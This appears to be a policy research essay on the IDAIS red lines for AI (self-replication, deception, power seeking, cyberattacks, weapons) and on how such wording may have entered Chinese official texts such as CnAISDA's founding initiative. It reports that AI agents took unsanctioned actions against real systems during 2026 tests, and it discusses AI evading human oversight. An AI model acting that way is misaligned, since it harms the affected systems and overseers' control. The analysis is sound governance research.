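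### Ability or conduct

The Beijing list is inconsistent about what it forbids. The lines on self-improvement, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is "able to" do, the line on power seeking limits what it does, and the line on weapons mostly concerns how much it helps other people. IDAIS published no explanation of the difference alongside the list.

A writer can easily turn a limit on an AI system's abilities into a limit on its conduct without noticing. In their introduction, Field and colleagues quote the line on self-improvement as "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". This leaves out the words "be able to", which their interview questions include.

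The choice determines when a regulator can step in. Testers can look for an ability before anyone releases a model, but conduct appears only once the system is running, and perhaps only after it has done harm. Most governments nonetheless regulate conduct. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They concluded that "enforcement waits on harm" because rules against what someone does with an AI system were nearly four times as common as rules against what a system can do.

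#### An AI that helps build its successor

The Beijing wording seems to allow an AI system to write most of the code for the next model while engineers check the results and approve each stage, because people both approve and assist. But it sets no minimum for how much those people must understand, so an engineer who approves a thousand changes without reading them might also satisfy it. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that once AI can run the whole research cycle, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove people from the process.

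A regulator could respond with a measurable requirement, such as the share of changes that a person must review. Another interviewee warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that motivated it. For example, a company could review every change and still not understand their combined effect.

The phrase "able to" suggests a stricter reading. A system that can copy itself with permission can usually do so without permission, unless a physical or technical barrier prevents it. On this reading, written approval isn't enough, and the red line requires a barrier that only a person can lift.

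Of the 25 researchers, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they were split on red lines. One thought that a threshold set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Almost all favoured transparency, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI. Because 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, the interviews are better evidence of the arguments than of how many researchers hold each view.

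#### A model that can attack but is kept from attacking

A developer can train a capable model to refuse requests for cyberattacks, and can also filter users' prompts and give full access only to trusted customers. With these safeguards, the product may be unable to carry out an attack even though the model can. The signatories wrote "AI system", which could mean the product with its safeguards. But they also wanted to prevent breaches by "developed or deployed systems", so an unreleased model in a laboratory can already cross a red line.

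One reason to judge a model by what it can do without its safeguards is that users find ways around them and a thief who steals the model can remove them. But the ability to find flaws in software helps people repair them as well as exploit them, so a ban on every model with that ability would also deprive defenders of it.

A workable compromise would be to call a system "able to" attack if determined people could get it to attack despite its safeguards. The developer would have to show that they could not, which fits the burden of proof that the signatories proposed. But the line would then be only as reliable as the tests.

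#### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two leading AI developers each reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

Whether any of these agents crossed a Beijing line depends on whether that line concerns conduct or ability. The line on cyberattacks concerns ability, which makes it stricter. An intrusion that caused little damage would not cross a line on conduct, because it would fall short of "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". But an agent that breaks into a real system without permission might have caused such losses in a different one, so the intrusion is evidence of the forbidden ability, though not proof. The line on power seeking does concern conduct.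 An agent that gains access nobody gave it has arguably increased its power, but whether it did so "unduly" is a matter of judgement.

Ability seems the better test for cyberattacks and self-replication, since the first real instance could do irreversible damage. Conduct makes more sense for power seeking, because almost any competent system could gain some influence if it tried. Limits on ability are also more useful for tracing the dialogues' wording in China. A Chinese rule against using AI for hacking could have come from ordinary criminal law, while a rule limiting what a model is able to do would be more unusual, and so closer to what the Beijing signatories asked for.

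### Zeng Yi's criticism

One of the most pointed criticisms of the Beijing list comes from Zeng, who signed it. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues write that the five lines seem to have come about "in a somewhat ad hoc manner", without a theory to explain or justify them, though they accept that the list was a first step. Zeng does support red lines in general. He endorsed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international appeal, and said that red lines need "unity of knowing and acting".

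Zeng and colleagues start from how an AI catastrophe would unfold. Something triggers a failure, the system begins to do harm, and the harm then grows until it threatens humanity. People can remove likely triggers, react quickly to the failure, or put obstacles between the failure and the catastrophe. From this the authors derive four lines of their own. AI must not

- be capable of bypassing or misleading human oversight;
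- help anyone to act against masses of people without their consent, for instance by surveillance or manipulation;
- change the operating rules of infrastructure, such as power grids or the internet, unless human operators authorise it;
- do independent research on technologies that do not benefit humanity, including weapons of mass destruction.

In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng adds that people, as well as machines, need red lines. He treats red lines as the passive part of the task and learning to live in harmony with AI as the active part.

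The best reply to the criticism is in Zeng and colleagues' own paper, which shows that all five Beijing lines fit under its four. Deception and power seeking belong under oversight, cyberattacks under infrastructure, and self-improvement and weapons under research. So the scientists in Beijing had found much the same dangers without the theory. The Beijing wording is also often easier to apply. Testers can at least start to check whether a model helps someone design a weapon of mass destruction, but to apply the paper's wording they would first have to argue about which technologies "benefit humanity". Zeng and colleagues admit that this phrase and several others need more precise definitions. A list also suits a diplomatic meeting, since people can agree that a machine must not help create a plague even if they don't agree on a theory of catastrophe.

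That reply doesn't cover the line on mass action, which, as the authors point out, has no counterpart in the Beijing list. They would make exceptions where society has approved, through democratic processes or individual consent. The signatories may have avoided mass surveillance because it is an awkward subject for a meeting of Chinese and Western experts in Beijing, or they may not have thought of it as a catastrophic risk. They never explained how they chose their five lines, so we can't tell which from the statement.

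## How an adviser's words could reach an official text, and how one could tell

After a dialogue, a Chinese scientist who wants the state to adopt a red line can propose it in several ways. Some are open to hundreds of people and others only to an invited guest, and most leave little evidence for an outsider to find.

| Route | Who may use it | What it can carry | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
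| Counsellor's memo | Appointed counsellors | Warnings, criticism, changes to a draft | Appointments, but not memos |
| Internal report | Academics, think tanks, officials, journalists | One problem and a proposed solution | None, by design |
| Academicians' report | Members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Long-range advice on science | Some reports, in yearly volumes |
| Ministry's expert committee | Appointed members | Principles and whole sentences | The finished text |
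| Standards committee | Institutes, companies and laboratories that take part | Definitions, test methods, numerical limits | The standard, usually with its drafters' names |
| Politburo lecture | An invited expert | A survey of the subject and suggestions | The speaker's name and a summary of Xi's remarks |
| Formal proposal | Legislators and members of political advisory bodies | A request to a government department | Sometimes the department's reply |
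| Briefing after Track II talks | Participants who know officials | Foreign views, or the statement itself | Usually none |

### Counsellors and their memos

Xue Lan is one of the State Council's counsellors, who belong to a consultative office directly under the cabinet. According to China's State Council (2014), the office makes suggestions to the cabinet's leading officials and proposes amendments to important draft laws, regulations and documents. A counsellor who sees a draft on AI could therefore suggest a sentence for it before the public knows the draft exists.

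Regional governments have counsellors too. Inner Mongolia's 2019 rules for counsellors apply the State Council's regulation, so they show roughly how the system works, though details may differ in Beijing. Counsellors may take their views to government leaders without going through a department. Departments must deal with their suggestions and report the outcome to the counsellors' office. A first term lasts up to five years, and nobody may serve past 70. Counsellors normally can't also be national legislators or political advisers, so one person will rarely have both a counsellor's access and the right to submit formal proposals.

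The same rules allow the government to dismiss a counsellor for activities that don't fit the post and have bad consequences. This wording is vague enough to make a counsellor hesitate to join foreigners in signing a statement the government might dislike. Counsellors must also keep state secrets, and the rules don't require anyone to publish their suggestions or the departments' responses.

### Internal reports

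Far more people can write an internal report, or *neican* (内参), a short paper meant only for leaders. The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* calls such reports a "highway to the 'heavenly court'" because they can reach leaders without passing through every level of the bureaucracy.

*Dig Deep and Reach Wide* (Zhao, 2022) explains how a report reaches China's leaders. The report's writer describes a problem, usually in 6,000 words or fewer, proposes a solution and identifies who should carry it out. A local party office, the Xinhua news agency or another approved channel sends the report to the party's General Office in Beijing. Editors there select reports and compile them into classified journals for the leaders. A leader may then write a comment, called a *pishi* (批示), on the report. Melbourne Asia Review's *Does academic opinion matter?* says reports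 become policy or political action through these comments, since they can contain instructions.

Before the 2010s, few people outside the party and government could use this system. Zhao names Hu Angang of Tsinghua as one of a handful of academics who influenced policy through personal connections. Then the leadership wanted better information than local officials and ministries were supplying, and local party offices began to compete for professors. In Yinchuan, every department must submit at least 20 reports a month. A report earns 25 points if the General Office in Beijing accepts it and 30 if a top leader comments on it. One scholar told Zhao that a ministry had asked her to turn one of her books into a 3,000-word report. Someone could condense a dialogue statement in the same way.

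With quotas like these, somebody has probably already written an internal report about loss of control. Finding one would therefore prove little, but a leader's comment on it would be significant. Zhao also found that people who write unwelcome reports risk little more than being ignored, although local officials resent criticism of themselves. A scientist might therefore write more bluntly in an internal report than in the *People's Daily*. Zhao interviewed 18 officials, scholars and administrators, whom he found through personal connections and their recommendations. His interviews are better evidence of how the system works than of how often it changes policy.

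Members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences have another route, through the advisory reports they write for the academy, which has published collections of them since 2009. The academy credits its members with helping to bring about the 863 programme, a state plan for high-technology research, though it has an interest in claiming such successes. This route would suit Andrew Yao, who is a member of the academy but has no known seat on a government committee.

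### Experts who write the text

An adviser who writes a memo or an internal report has to persuade an official, whose staff may then reword the idea. Members of a ministry's expert committee can write the text themselves, so their exact wording is more likely to survive. In a study published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), Sheehan describes Chinese AI rulemaking as a "policy funnel", with think tanks, academics and government advisers at the wide end and regulators further down. He names the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and an institute at Tsinghua as notable sources of ideas for the ministries.

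Under the State Council's 2017 order on rule-making, however, a ministry may not add to the duties of citizens or companies without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Even if Xue's committee persuaded the Ministry of Science and Technology to ban models that can copy themselves, the ministry would need such a basis. The order also allows ministries to invite proposals for new rules from the public, so an adviser could make the case openly.

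Outsiders can read the finished text and sometimes an earlier draft. Singer and colleagues compared the draft and final versions of China's 2023 rules on generative AI and found the final version less restrictive. Such a comparison shows what changed but not who asked for the change.

Technical standards can include definitions, test procedures and numbers, which principles usually lack. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites a Chinese AI safety standard that specifies what companies must disclose about their models. The two CAICT staff who signed the Shanghai statement may be able to get their ideas into such standards. Chinese standards usually list the organisations and people who drafted them, so this route leaves the best public record. If a signatory's name appeared on a standard for testing models for self-replication,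 a researcher would at least know who could have introduced the idea. But a standard can describe how to measure a dangerous ability without forbidding it.

### Lectures, proposals and briefings

Nobody can apply to lecture the Politburo. Its study sessions take place about every six weeks, usually after a full meeting, according to the translators of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In April 2025, Zheng Nanning gave the lecture, the members discussed it and his suggestions, and Xi Jinping gave a speech. Xinhua's summary has one sentence on the lecture, and almost all the rest is on Xi's speech.

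Xi spoke the same afternoon, so his staff had presumably written most of his speech before Zheng lectured. If a lecturer influences what Xi says, it probably happens while both texts are being prepared, out of public view. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of experts' comments on the April session, Paul Triolo writes that Xi also uses these sessions to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. The party may therefore choose a lecturer who suits a message it has already settled on.

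Legislators and political advisers can submit proposals to government departments. The party's 2022 regulation on political consultation keeps the advisory bodies' consultations under the party's centralised leadership, so these bodies are not independent of it. Proposals sometimes leave a public record. In 2025 a political adviser in Shanghai proposed that AI should help judge the city's science prizes. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission marked the proposal "resolved and adopted" in its published reply, *对市政协十四届三次会议第0042号提案的答复* (2025). But the commission was already using AI to match experts with entries, and for the rest it promised further study and trials. Counting "adopted" proposals would therefore overestimate how much the advisers had changed.

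After Track II talks, participants can use any of these routes for which they qualify, or brief an official they know. Chinese think tanks also circulate reports to ministries and party offices and host "Track 1.5" dialogues, in which officials join the experts (Mokry 2025, *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*). In a briefing, a participant can tell officials what foreign scientists would accept, which is hard to learn from a published statement.

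### A precedent from foreign policy

Mokry studies how Chinese scholars and think tanks influence foreign policy, including China's campaign to reform the institutions that govern the world economy. Since 2016, senior officials have put more emphasis on this reform and on a greater voice for developing countries. Analysts at the Shanghai Institute for International Studies and the Guangdong Institute for International Strategies wrote reports that identified faults in the existing system, which gave the government a rationale for changing it. The analysts also explained how the government could proceed, for instance by presenting the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment abroad, as open to all kinds of states and organisations. Mokry concludes that the analysts influenced the government's increased focus on reform.

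Neither institute was close to the central government. Provincial or municipal authorities oversaw them, and they usually met central officials only at lower-level seminars. Mokry attributes their success to government demand for policy advice. In 2015 a central guideline instructed government agencies to share their policy needs with think tanks and to consult them through hearings and seminars. Funding also seems to have grown. The analysts supplied a reason for the change and practical steps to achieve it.

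She also describes scholars who had influence even when the state was asking for little advice, because they were close to the state. Many had worked for the government or the army and sat on advisory committees. Wang Yiwei, for example, argued in 2016 that China should offer widely applicable solutions to international problems, as the United States had done. From 2021 China announced a series of global initiatives.

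These cases make it plausible that the dialogues' signatories could influence policy, but they are easier cases than AI red lines. They mostly concern what China says to the world, and no Chinese company had to give up a product. Many other people could also have suggested the same thing in the five years between Wang's argument and the first of the new initiatives. And influence is harder to detect when a government's demand for advice is strong, because analysts who answer its request may only be supplying arguments for a decision it has already made.

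If Mokry is right about demand, the signatories' chances of influencing policy depend partly on whether leaders are asking for advice on catastrophic AI risks. She looks for signs of this demand in funding calls, policy documents and leaders' speeches. Even a well-connected signatory may achieve little while the leadership cares mainly about growth, though a serious accident may get a hearing for signatories with fewer connections.

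### The argument for influence

To conclude that the red lines shaped Chinese policy through the advisers, one has to accept four premises:

- the advisers have access to people who write or approve official texts;
- they use that access to promote the red lines;
- the content survives as it passes through other hands;
- the state acts because of what they told it.

Access is the easiest of these to establish, at least for Xue. It is much harder to show that he or anyone else used it for the red lines. On 24 March 2024, two weeks after the Beijing dialogue, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin spoke on the same panel at the China Development Forum, which a State Council research centre organises. A deputy head of the centre chaired the panel. According to the forum's published record, Xue listed five challenges in governing AI. Four of them were that regulation moves more slowly than the technology, that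 officials and companies each lack information the other has, that misusing AI costs far less than preventing misuse, and that no single country or organisation can solve the problem alone. None of these four sets a limit on what an AI system may be able to do.

A recommendation can also weaken before it reaches an official text. A scientist might write that no AI system should be able to copy itself without human approval. An editor shortening the report could turn this into a warning about loss of control, and a drafter who wants every ministry to agree could turn the warning into a call for safe development.

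Showing that the advisers changed a policy requires comparing it with what the state would have done without them. If the Cyberspace Administration was going to require the same test anyway, the advisers did not change the policy, even if they supplied a paragraph of the text.

An argument with four premises can be weak even when each premise looks fairly likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 70 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent.

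Only one of the advisers has to succeed, but their chances are not independent. Several of them work at the same university, and they are all trying to persuade the same leadership. If that leadership doesn't want binding limits on AI, they will probably all fail. The chance of at least one success is therefore lower than the figure of about 75 per cent that would apply to five advisers with independent 24 per cent chances.

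### Other explanations for the same texts

Chinese official texts could also come to resemble the dialogues' statements if the state is using the advisers mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Singer and colleagues think the government supports CnAISDA, the network of Chinese AI safety institutions, largely because it wants to take part in global discussions. If so, red-line language should appear in speeches and documents for foreigners, but Chinese developers should face few new duties. However, Singer and colleagues also expect the network's main effect to come from the political capital its members gain, so an adviser whom the state first valued as a representative abroad might later be consulted on domestic rules.

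The dialogues and the state may also have drawn on a common source. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies and found moderate or strong overlap on every major category of AI risk except privacy. Most of the documents were from 2023 or later, and all were collected in April 2024, only weeks after the Beijing dialogue, so the Beijing statement had almost no time to influence the documents. The researchers relied on discussion among themselves rather than a formal measure of agreement between coders, so their grades partly reflect their judgement. One of the two lead authors works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues and would benefit more from a finding that they had created the common ground.

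Chinese officials can also read foreign work for themselves. Sheehan describes regulators willing to adapt ideas from abroad, whether from a friend or a rival. China signed the declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which warned of catastrophic harm from advanced AI. An official who wanted to write about that danger could have started from a text that the Chinese government had endorsed.

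The advisers may instead be repeating what the state already says. Mokry found that Chinese experts both reproduce official narratives and shape policy, often in the same work. After 2016 the state tightened ideological control of universities, and scholars who wanted prestigious grants increasingly had to write in the party's terms. Zhao argues that career and financial rewards have made academics more attentive to the party's needs. So when a professor and a minister use the same phrase, the professor may have picked it up from the minister.

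These explanations are compatible with one another and with the argument for influence. A phrase could begin in a party document, pass into a dialogue statement because a Chinese participant knew it would be acceptable at home, and return to Beijing with foreign signatures under it. The state would then have gained support for its own wording, which is also a kind of influence, but one that runs from the state to the dialogue.

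### Five tests for a claim of influence

Outsiders need a trace, meaning public evidence that wording or an idea passed from one document or person to another. Five tests help distinguish a trace from a coincidental resemblance.

To pass the test of timing, the official text has to come after the statement. Publication dates can mislead, because drafters may have settled the wording of an official text months before it appears. Chinese participants also know what a dialogue is discussing before its statement comes out, so they could pass an idea on early. The test is mainly useful for identifying cases in which the advisers were repeating the state.

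A shared phrase is stronger evidence of influence if officials were unlikely to use it anyway. If a phrase had an 80 per cent chance of appearing in an official text with influence from the dialogues and a 60 per cent chance without it, finding the phrase would favour influence by only 4 to 3. A rarer phrase, with chances of 30 and 3 per cent, would favour influence by 10 to 1. The call for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI is weak evidence because Chinese leaders had already used it at the Politburo's 2018 study session, as Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI note in DigiChina's collection. A text's structure can be as distinctive as its words. If an official list named the same five dangers as the Beijing statement, and also used the limit on deception to protect the other four limits, the match would be hard to explain as a coincidence even if every sentence were new.

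There should be a known route from the statement to the official text, through a named person who knew the statement and also helped to write or review the text, or to brief the people who wrote it. A committee's membership list or a standard's list of drafters can establish this, but it is not enough that a signatory works in the same city as the ministry.

Before attributing official wording to an adviser, a researcher has to rule out more likely sources by searching for earlier uses of the wording, above all in Chinese. In DigiChina's collection, Scott Singer traces one of Xi's phrases from April 2025 to the dialogues' Venice statement, while Wagner and Zhou find that Chinese documents from 2021 and early 2025 already described mechanisms like the ones Xi called for. A single older document that the search missed can overturn such an attribution.

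The best evidence of an adviser's influence would be the state doing something it would probably not have done otherwise, such as testing models for self-replication, delaying a release or moving money to safety research from something else. Statements to foreigners are easy to make, so they may show only that the adviser has a seat at meetings abroad. The change should also match the red line. More inspections of chatbots for political content would not count, even if officials justified them as AI safety.

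A text that passes every test except the one for changed conduct could show that the dialogues' wording reached the state, but not that the red lines had become policy. The state could also start to restrict dangerous models for its own reasons, without anyone having read the statements.

### What secrecy does to the evidence

Internal reports and counsellors' memos are hidden from the public, so finding no trace of an adviser's influence is weaker evidence against it than it may seem. How much weaker depends on the route the advice took. Suppose a researcher initially thinks influence and no influence are equally likely. If influence through internal reports would leave no public trace nine times out of ten, and no influence would always leave none, then finding nothing lowers the probability of influence only from 50 to 47 per cent.

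If there is a 50 per cent chance that advisers had influence through a technical standard, and such influence would leave a visible trace eight times out of ten, then finding no trace lowers the probability to 17 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why missing evidence matters more in some cases than in others. The lack of a leaked memo means almost nothing, but if years of published standards and regulations contained no limit on what a model is able to do, that would be substantial evidence against the claim that the red lines had become policy.

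Secrecy doesn't support the argument for influence either, because a claim that the advisers succeeded through secret papers can't be checked and could be made about any group of professors with a cause. There is also some reason to expect successes to leak, since a leader's comment on a report brings credit to its author and the office that submitted it, which gives people a motive to let it be known. Details can also surface much later. Wang Shaoguang, an emeritus professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reconstructed six historical cases of internal reports reaching top leaders, in work presented by The East is Read.

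A change in conduct is harder to hide than a memo. Regulators can give a company private instructions, but a rule that binds every developer has to be public enough for them to follow.

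## How dialogue wording entered the founding text of China's AI safety network

CnAISDA, China's network of AI safety institutions, presented a founding initiative at its launch in Paris in February 2025. Parts of the initiative closely match the statements the scientists signed in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Readers can check the match in both the English and Chinese versions, and the Chinese version is more revealing.

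### From a conference panel to Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. According to Singer and colleagues, the first sign that China might want one too came in June 2024, at the Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference. Several Chinese panellists there welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute in reply to comments by Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month.

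After the Third Plenum in July called for oversight of AI *anquan*, several groups seem to have competed to become the national institute. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute.

In September 2024, the month of the Venice dialogue, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This is a literal translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA launched five months later. So the founders had probably settled on the name, and on a network instead of a single institute, around the time the scientists met in Venice. The Venice statement could have influenced what the founders wrote, but it probably didn't influence their decision to create the network.

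No official announcement came for the rest of the year. Meanwhile, the United States planned to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in November. In a preview of the meeting, Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua University said it expected the event to set a new direction for AI governance worldwide. A country without an institute would presumably have found it harder to gain a place at such meetings. By February 2025, ten jurisdictions had AI safety institutes.

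China divided the task among existing organisations, as Canada, France and India had each done, which spared the government from choosing between the rival groups. CnAISDA debuted at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance and Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event.

### Members without a staff

Singer and colleagues name Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state-affiliated think tank CAICT among the network's members. Zeng, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also takes part. Most of these institutions have hosted the dialogues or employ signatories.

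The China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is the surprising member because it has little to do with AI in particular. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and offers testing services to the arms industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration for the network, or that it may represent industry's interests among members who worry mostly about safety.

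In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. Its website seemed to be only in English, which suggests that the founders wanted foreigners to read it.

The network does not test models either, though some of its members do, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI. They check for output that China considers harmful to its image, and sometimes for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. They were already doing this before they joined. Singer and colleagues found the quality of the tests hard to judge.

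It is also unclear which ministry supports the network. Fu wrote that its founders had government support but did not name a department. Singer and colleagues think it could be the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. CnAISDA seems to have no authority to make a Chinese developer register, test or withdraw a model.

### The initiative beside the statements

The initiative has an introduction and six proposals. Singer and colleagues reprint it in both languages from a longer document that CnAISDA shared at the launch. They note that it mentions red lines and early-warning thresholds, but they don't compare it line by line with the dialogues' statements. The table makes that comparison for the passages that match best. It quotes the statements in IDAIS's published English, and its last column is a literal translation of the initiative's Chinese version.

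| Subject | Dialogue statement | Initiative, English version | Initiative, Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Beijing: "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" | "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" | the means to curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models |
| Cooperation | Venice: "initial steps by the international community show cooperation […] is achievable" | "existing steps by the international community show" a strong willingness to cooperate | the international community's current positive steps show a strong wish to cooperate |
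| Safety institutes | Venice: "to advance testing, research and standards-setting" | "to accelerate evaluation, research, and standard setting" | to speed up the work of evaluation, research and standard-setting |
| Red lines | Venice: "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" | "establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" | further establish scientific consensus on risks and red lines |
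| Early warning | Venice: "set early-warning thresholds" | "set early warning thresholds" | give early warning |

Besides sharing the words in the table, the Beijing statement and the initiative present the same two ideas in the same order, each in a single sentence. The Beijing statement calls for governments to have "visibility into the most advanced AI in their borders" and then the means to stop dangerous models. The initiative calls for the international community to know about the most advanced systems and then be able to curb dangerous models.

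The initiative's Chinese version of this sentence is closer to the Beijing statement than its English version, which looks like a loose paraphrase. The Chinese reads 具备遏制危险模型分发和运营的手段. Here 分发 means "distribution", as in the Beijing statement, and 手段 means "means", which is close to "levers" and has no counterpart in the English version. The English version also has the odd phrase "potentially most advanced AI systems", which makes sense as a mistranslation of Chinese words meaning "the most advanced AI systems that may exist". So the drafters probably wrote this passage in Chinese first, and a translator then unintentionally moved it further from the Beijing statement.

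The official Chinese version of the Beijing statement allows a stricter check. If the drafters copied from that version, its sentence on registration should contain the words 分发, 运营 ("operation") and 手段. If it uses other words for all three, the drafters more likely worked from the English or from memory, which would weaken the case that they copied directly from the Beijing statement.

#### Venice in Chinese

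For the Venice statement the Chinese texts can be compared directly, because Tsinghua AIR reprinted the official translation in September 2024.

| Meaning | Venice, official Chinese translation | Initiative, Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| positive steps show that, even in … | 积极举措表明,即使在 | 积极举措表明,即使在 |
| countries have, one after another, set up … | 各国陆续设立了 | 各国陆续设立了 |
| advance the work of evaluation, research and standard-setting | 推进测评、研究和标准制定工作 | 推进测评、研究和标准制定工作 |
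| further establish scientific consensus on risks and red lines | 在风险和红线问题上进一步建立科学共识 | 在风险和红线方面进一步建立科学共识 |
| early warning | 建立预警阈值 (set early-warning thresholds) | 进行预警 (give early warning) |

In the row on evaluation, research and standards, the initiative and the Venice translation share thirteen consecutive characters. Singer and colleagues observe that these three tasks largely parallel the functions that Britain's institute announced in 2023. The idea may well have come from there, but the initiative's Chinese wording matches the Venice translation.

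The English Venice statement says that states "established" safety institutes. The Chinese translator added 陆续, "one after another", and the initiative has the same word in the same place. Someone translating the English afresh might have left it out, so the drafters probably either used the published Chinese translation or included someone who had helped to write it. 陆续 is a common word, so it would prove little if the rest of the sentence were different.

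The introduction may refer to the dialogues. The drafters mention "various consensuses formed within the scientific community" as evidence that countries are willing to cooperate. The Chinese titles of the Beijing and Venice statements both include the word "consensus" (共识), but the drafters don't name any statement and could have meant others.

#### The missing thresholds

In item 3, the English version follows Venice more closely than the Chinese does. In the English, CnAISDA wanted to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese mentions only early warning of such systems. A threshold has to be defined in advance. Without one, early warning could take almost any form, such as a phone call after a worrying test.

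The two versions also differ in item 2. The English includes a call to combat "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation", but the Chinese mentions only making and spreading false information. In both places, the English contains something that the Chinese lacks. The translator may have worked from an earlier Chinese draft that was later shortened, or may have added familiar phrases without thinking. The first explanation would mean that the drafters considered thresholds and then removed them from the version for domestic readers. The texts alone don't show which explanation is right.

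A third difference matches the network's name, which puts safety first in English and development first in Chinese. The sentence on geopolitical tension describes a wish to cooperate on "AI safety and governance" in the English version, but on "AI development and safety governance" in the Chinese. The corresponding passage of the Venice statement did not mention development in either language.

### Phrases from the government

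Much of CnAISDA's initiative comes from sources other than the dialogues. Its opening sentence, "Artificial intelligence (AI) is a new area of human development", also opens the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which the government launched in October 2023. In Chinese, the two sentences differ by a single grammatical particle.

The longest identical passage, 23 characters about preventing and combating terrorism, extremist forces and transnational organised crime, also comes from the government. It appears in both CnAISDA's item 2 and the Chinese version of the ministry's text. Other phrases from the same source include the Chinese words that introduce the list of proposals and "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits", a standard formula of Chinese diplomacy.

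The ministry welcomed "governments, international organizations, companies" and others to take part in governing AI. CnAISDA's drafters copied most of this list but replaced governments with AI safety institutes. This gave their own kind of organisation a role in a sentence that Chinese diplomats would recognise as official. The proposals to make the United Nations the central platform and to help developing countries govern AI also follow the government's priorities, though less literally.

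However, the government's text can't be the source of the passages in the two tables. It includes demands that AI remain under human control and for a testing system based on levels of risk, but it doesn't mention red lines, early warning, dangerous models or existential risk. The drafters seem to have taken diplomatic language from the government and most of what they wrote about catastrophic risk from the dialogues.

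### What the drafters left out

The initiative does not mention any of the five red lines: self-replication, power seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception by AI systems. It uses the term "red lines" in both English and Chinese (红线), but only in a request for scientists and governments to reach more agreement about them.

The Venice signatories had asked for the same agreement, but they first gave it a definite starting point. They wrote that developers must show that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". The initiative includes the request but omits that sentence. A Chinese official who read only the initiative would not learn that a list existed, or that Xue and Yao had signed it eleven months earlier.

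The initiative also drops the means of enforcement. It keeps the Beijing registration scheme's aims, to know about the most advanced systems and to stop dangerous ones, but does not include registration. It assigns those aims to "the international community" instead of to governments within their own borders, so no particular authority would be at fault if nobody acted.

The founding text omits the international audit of national rules, the independent audit of developers, the safety case, and the principle that developers must prove their systems safe. It replaces the request to spend at least a third of research budgets on safety with a call to "increase investment", with no figure.

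Conditional access to markets was probably the hardest demand for a Chinese network to repeat. In its 2023 initiative, the Chinese government opposes "exclusive groups" and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. Chinese officials might see an audit that could shut a country out of world markets as another such measure. The Beijing signatories wanted the audit to apply to every country, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other, but the network's founders had good reason to avoid the subject.

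Some of this may appear in the part of the launch document that Singer and colleagues did not reprint. Even so, CnAISDA asked other countries to support the six proposals, and a government could endorse all six without restricting any model.

### Applying the five tests

The dates are consistent with the initiative borrowing from the dialogue statements. It appeared eleven months after the Beijing statement and five months after the Venice statement, and Tsinghua AIR had published the Chinese translation of the Venice statement by 18 September 2024. A draft of the initiative could predate that translation, but then the identical Chinese passages would have a stranger explanation, such as the Venice translator having copied from an unpublished document of the network.

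The wording is also distinctive enough to suggest borrowing. Both texts describe the world's safety institutes in the same thirteen characters, then ask for further consensus on "risks and red lines" immediately before turning to early warning. Two groups of experts working independently would be much less likely to match in these ways than to both write about red lines or use "catastrophic or existential risks", a stock phrase among people who worry about advanced AI. The content was also unusual for such a launch. Singer and colleagues report that when France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control.

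CnAISDA has not said who wrote its initiative, but the network has known links to the dialogues. Xue and Yao had signed both statements, and the institutes they head hosted the event at which CnAISDA presented the initiative. The Beijing Academy of AI, a member of the network, had co-hosted the Beijing dialogue. According to Tsinghua AIR, over thirty experts took part in that dialogue, including some who did not sign its statement. Any participant, or an assistant, could have brought the wording to the network.

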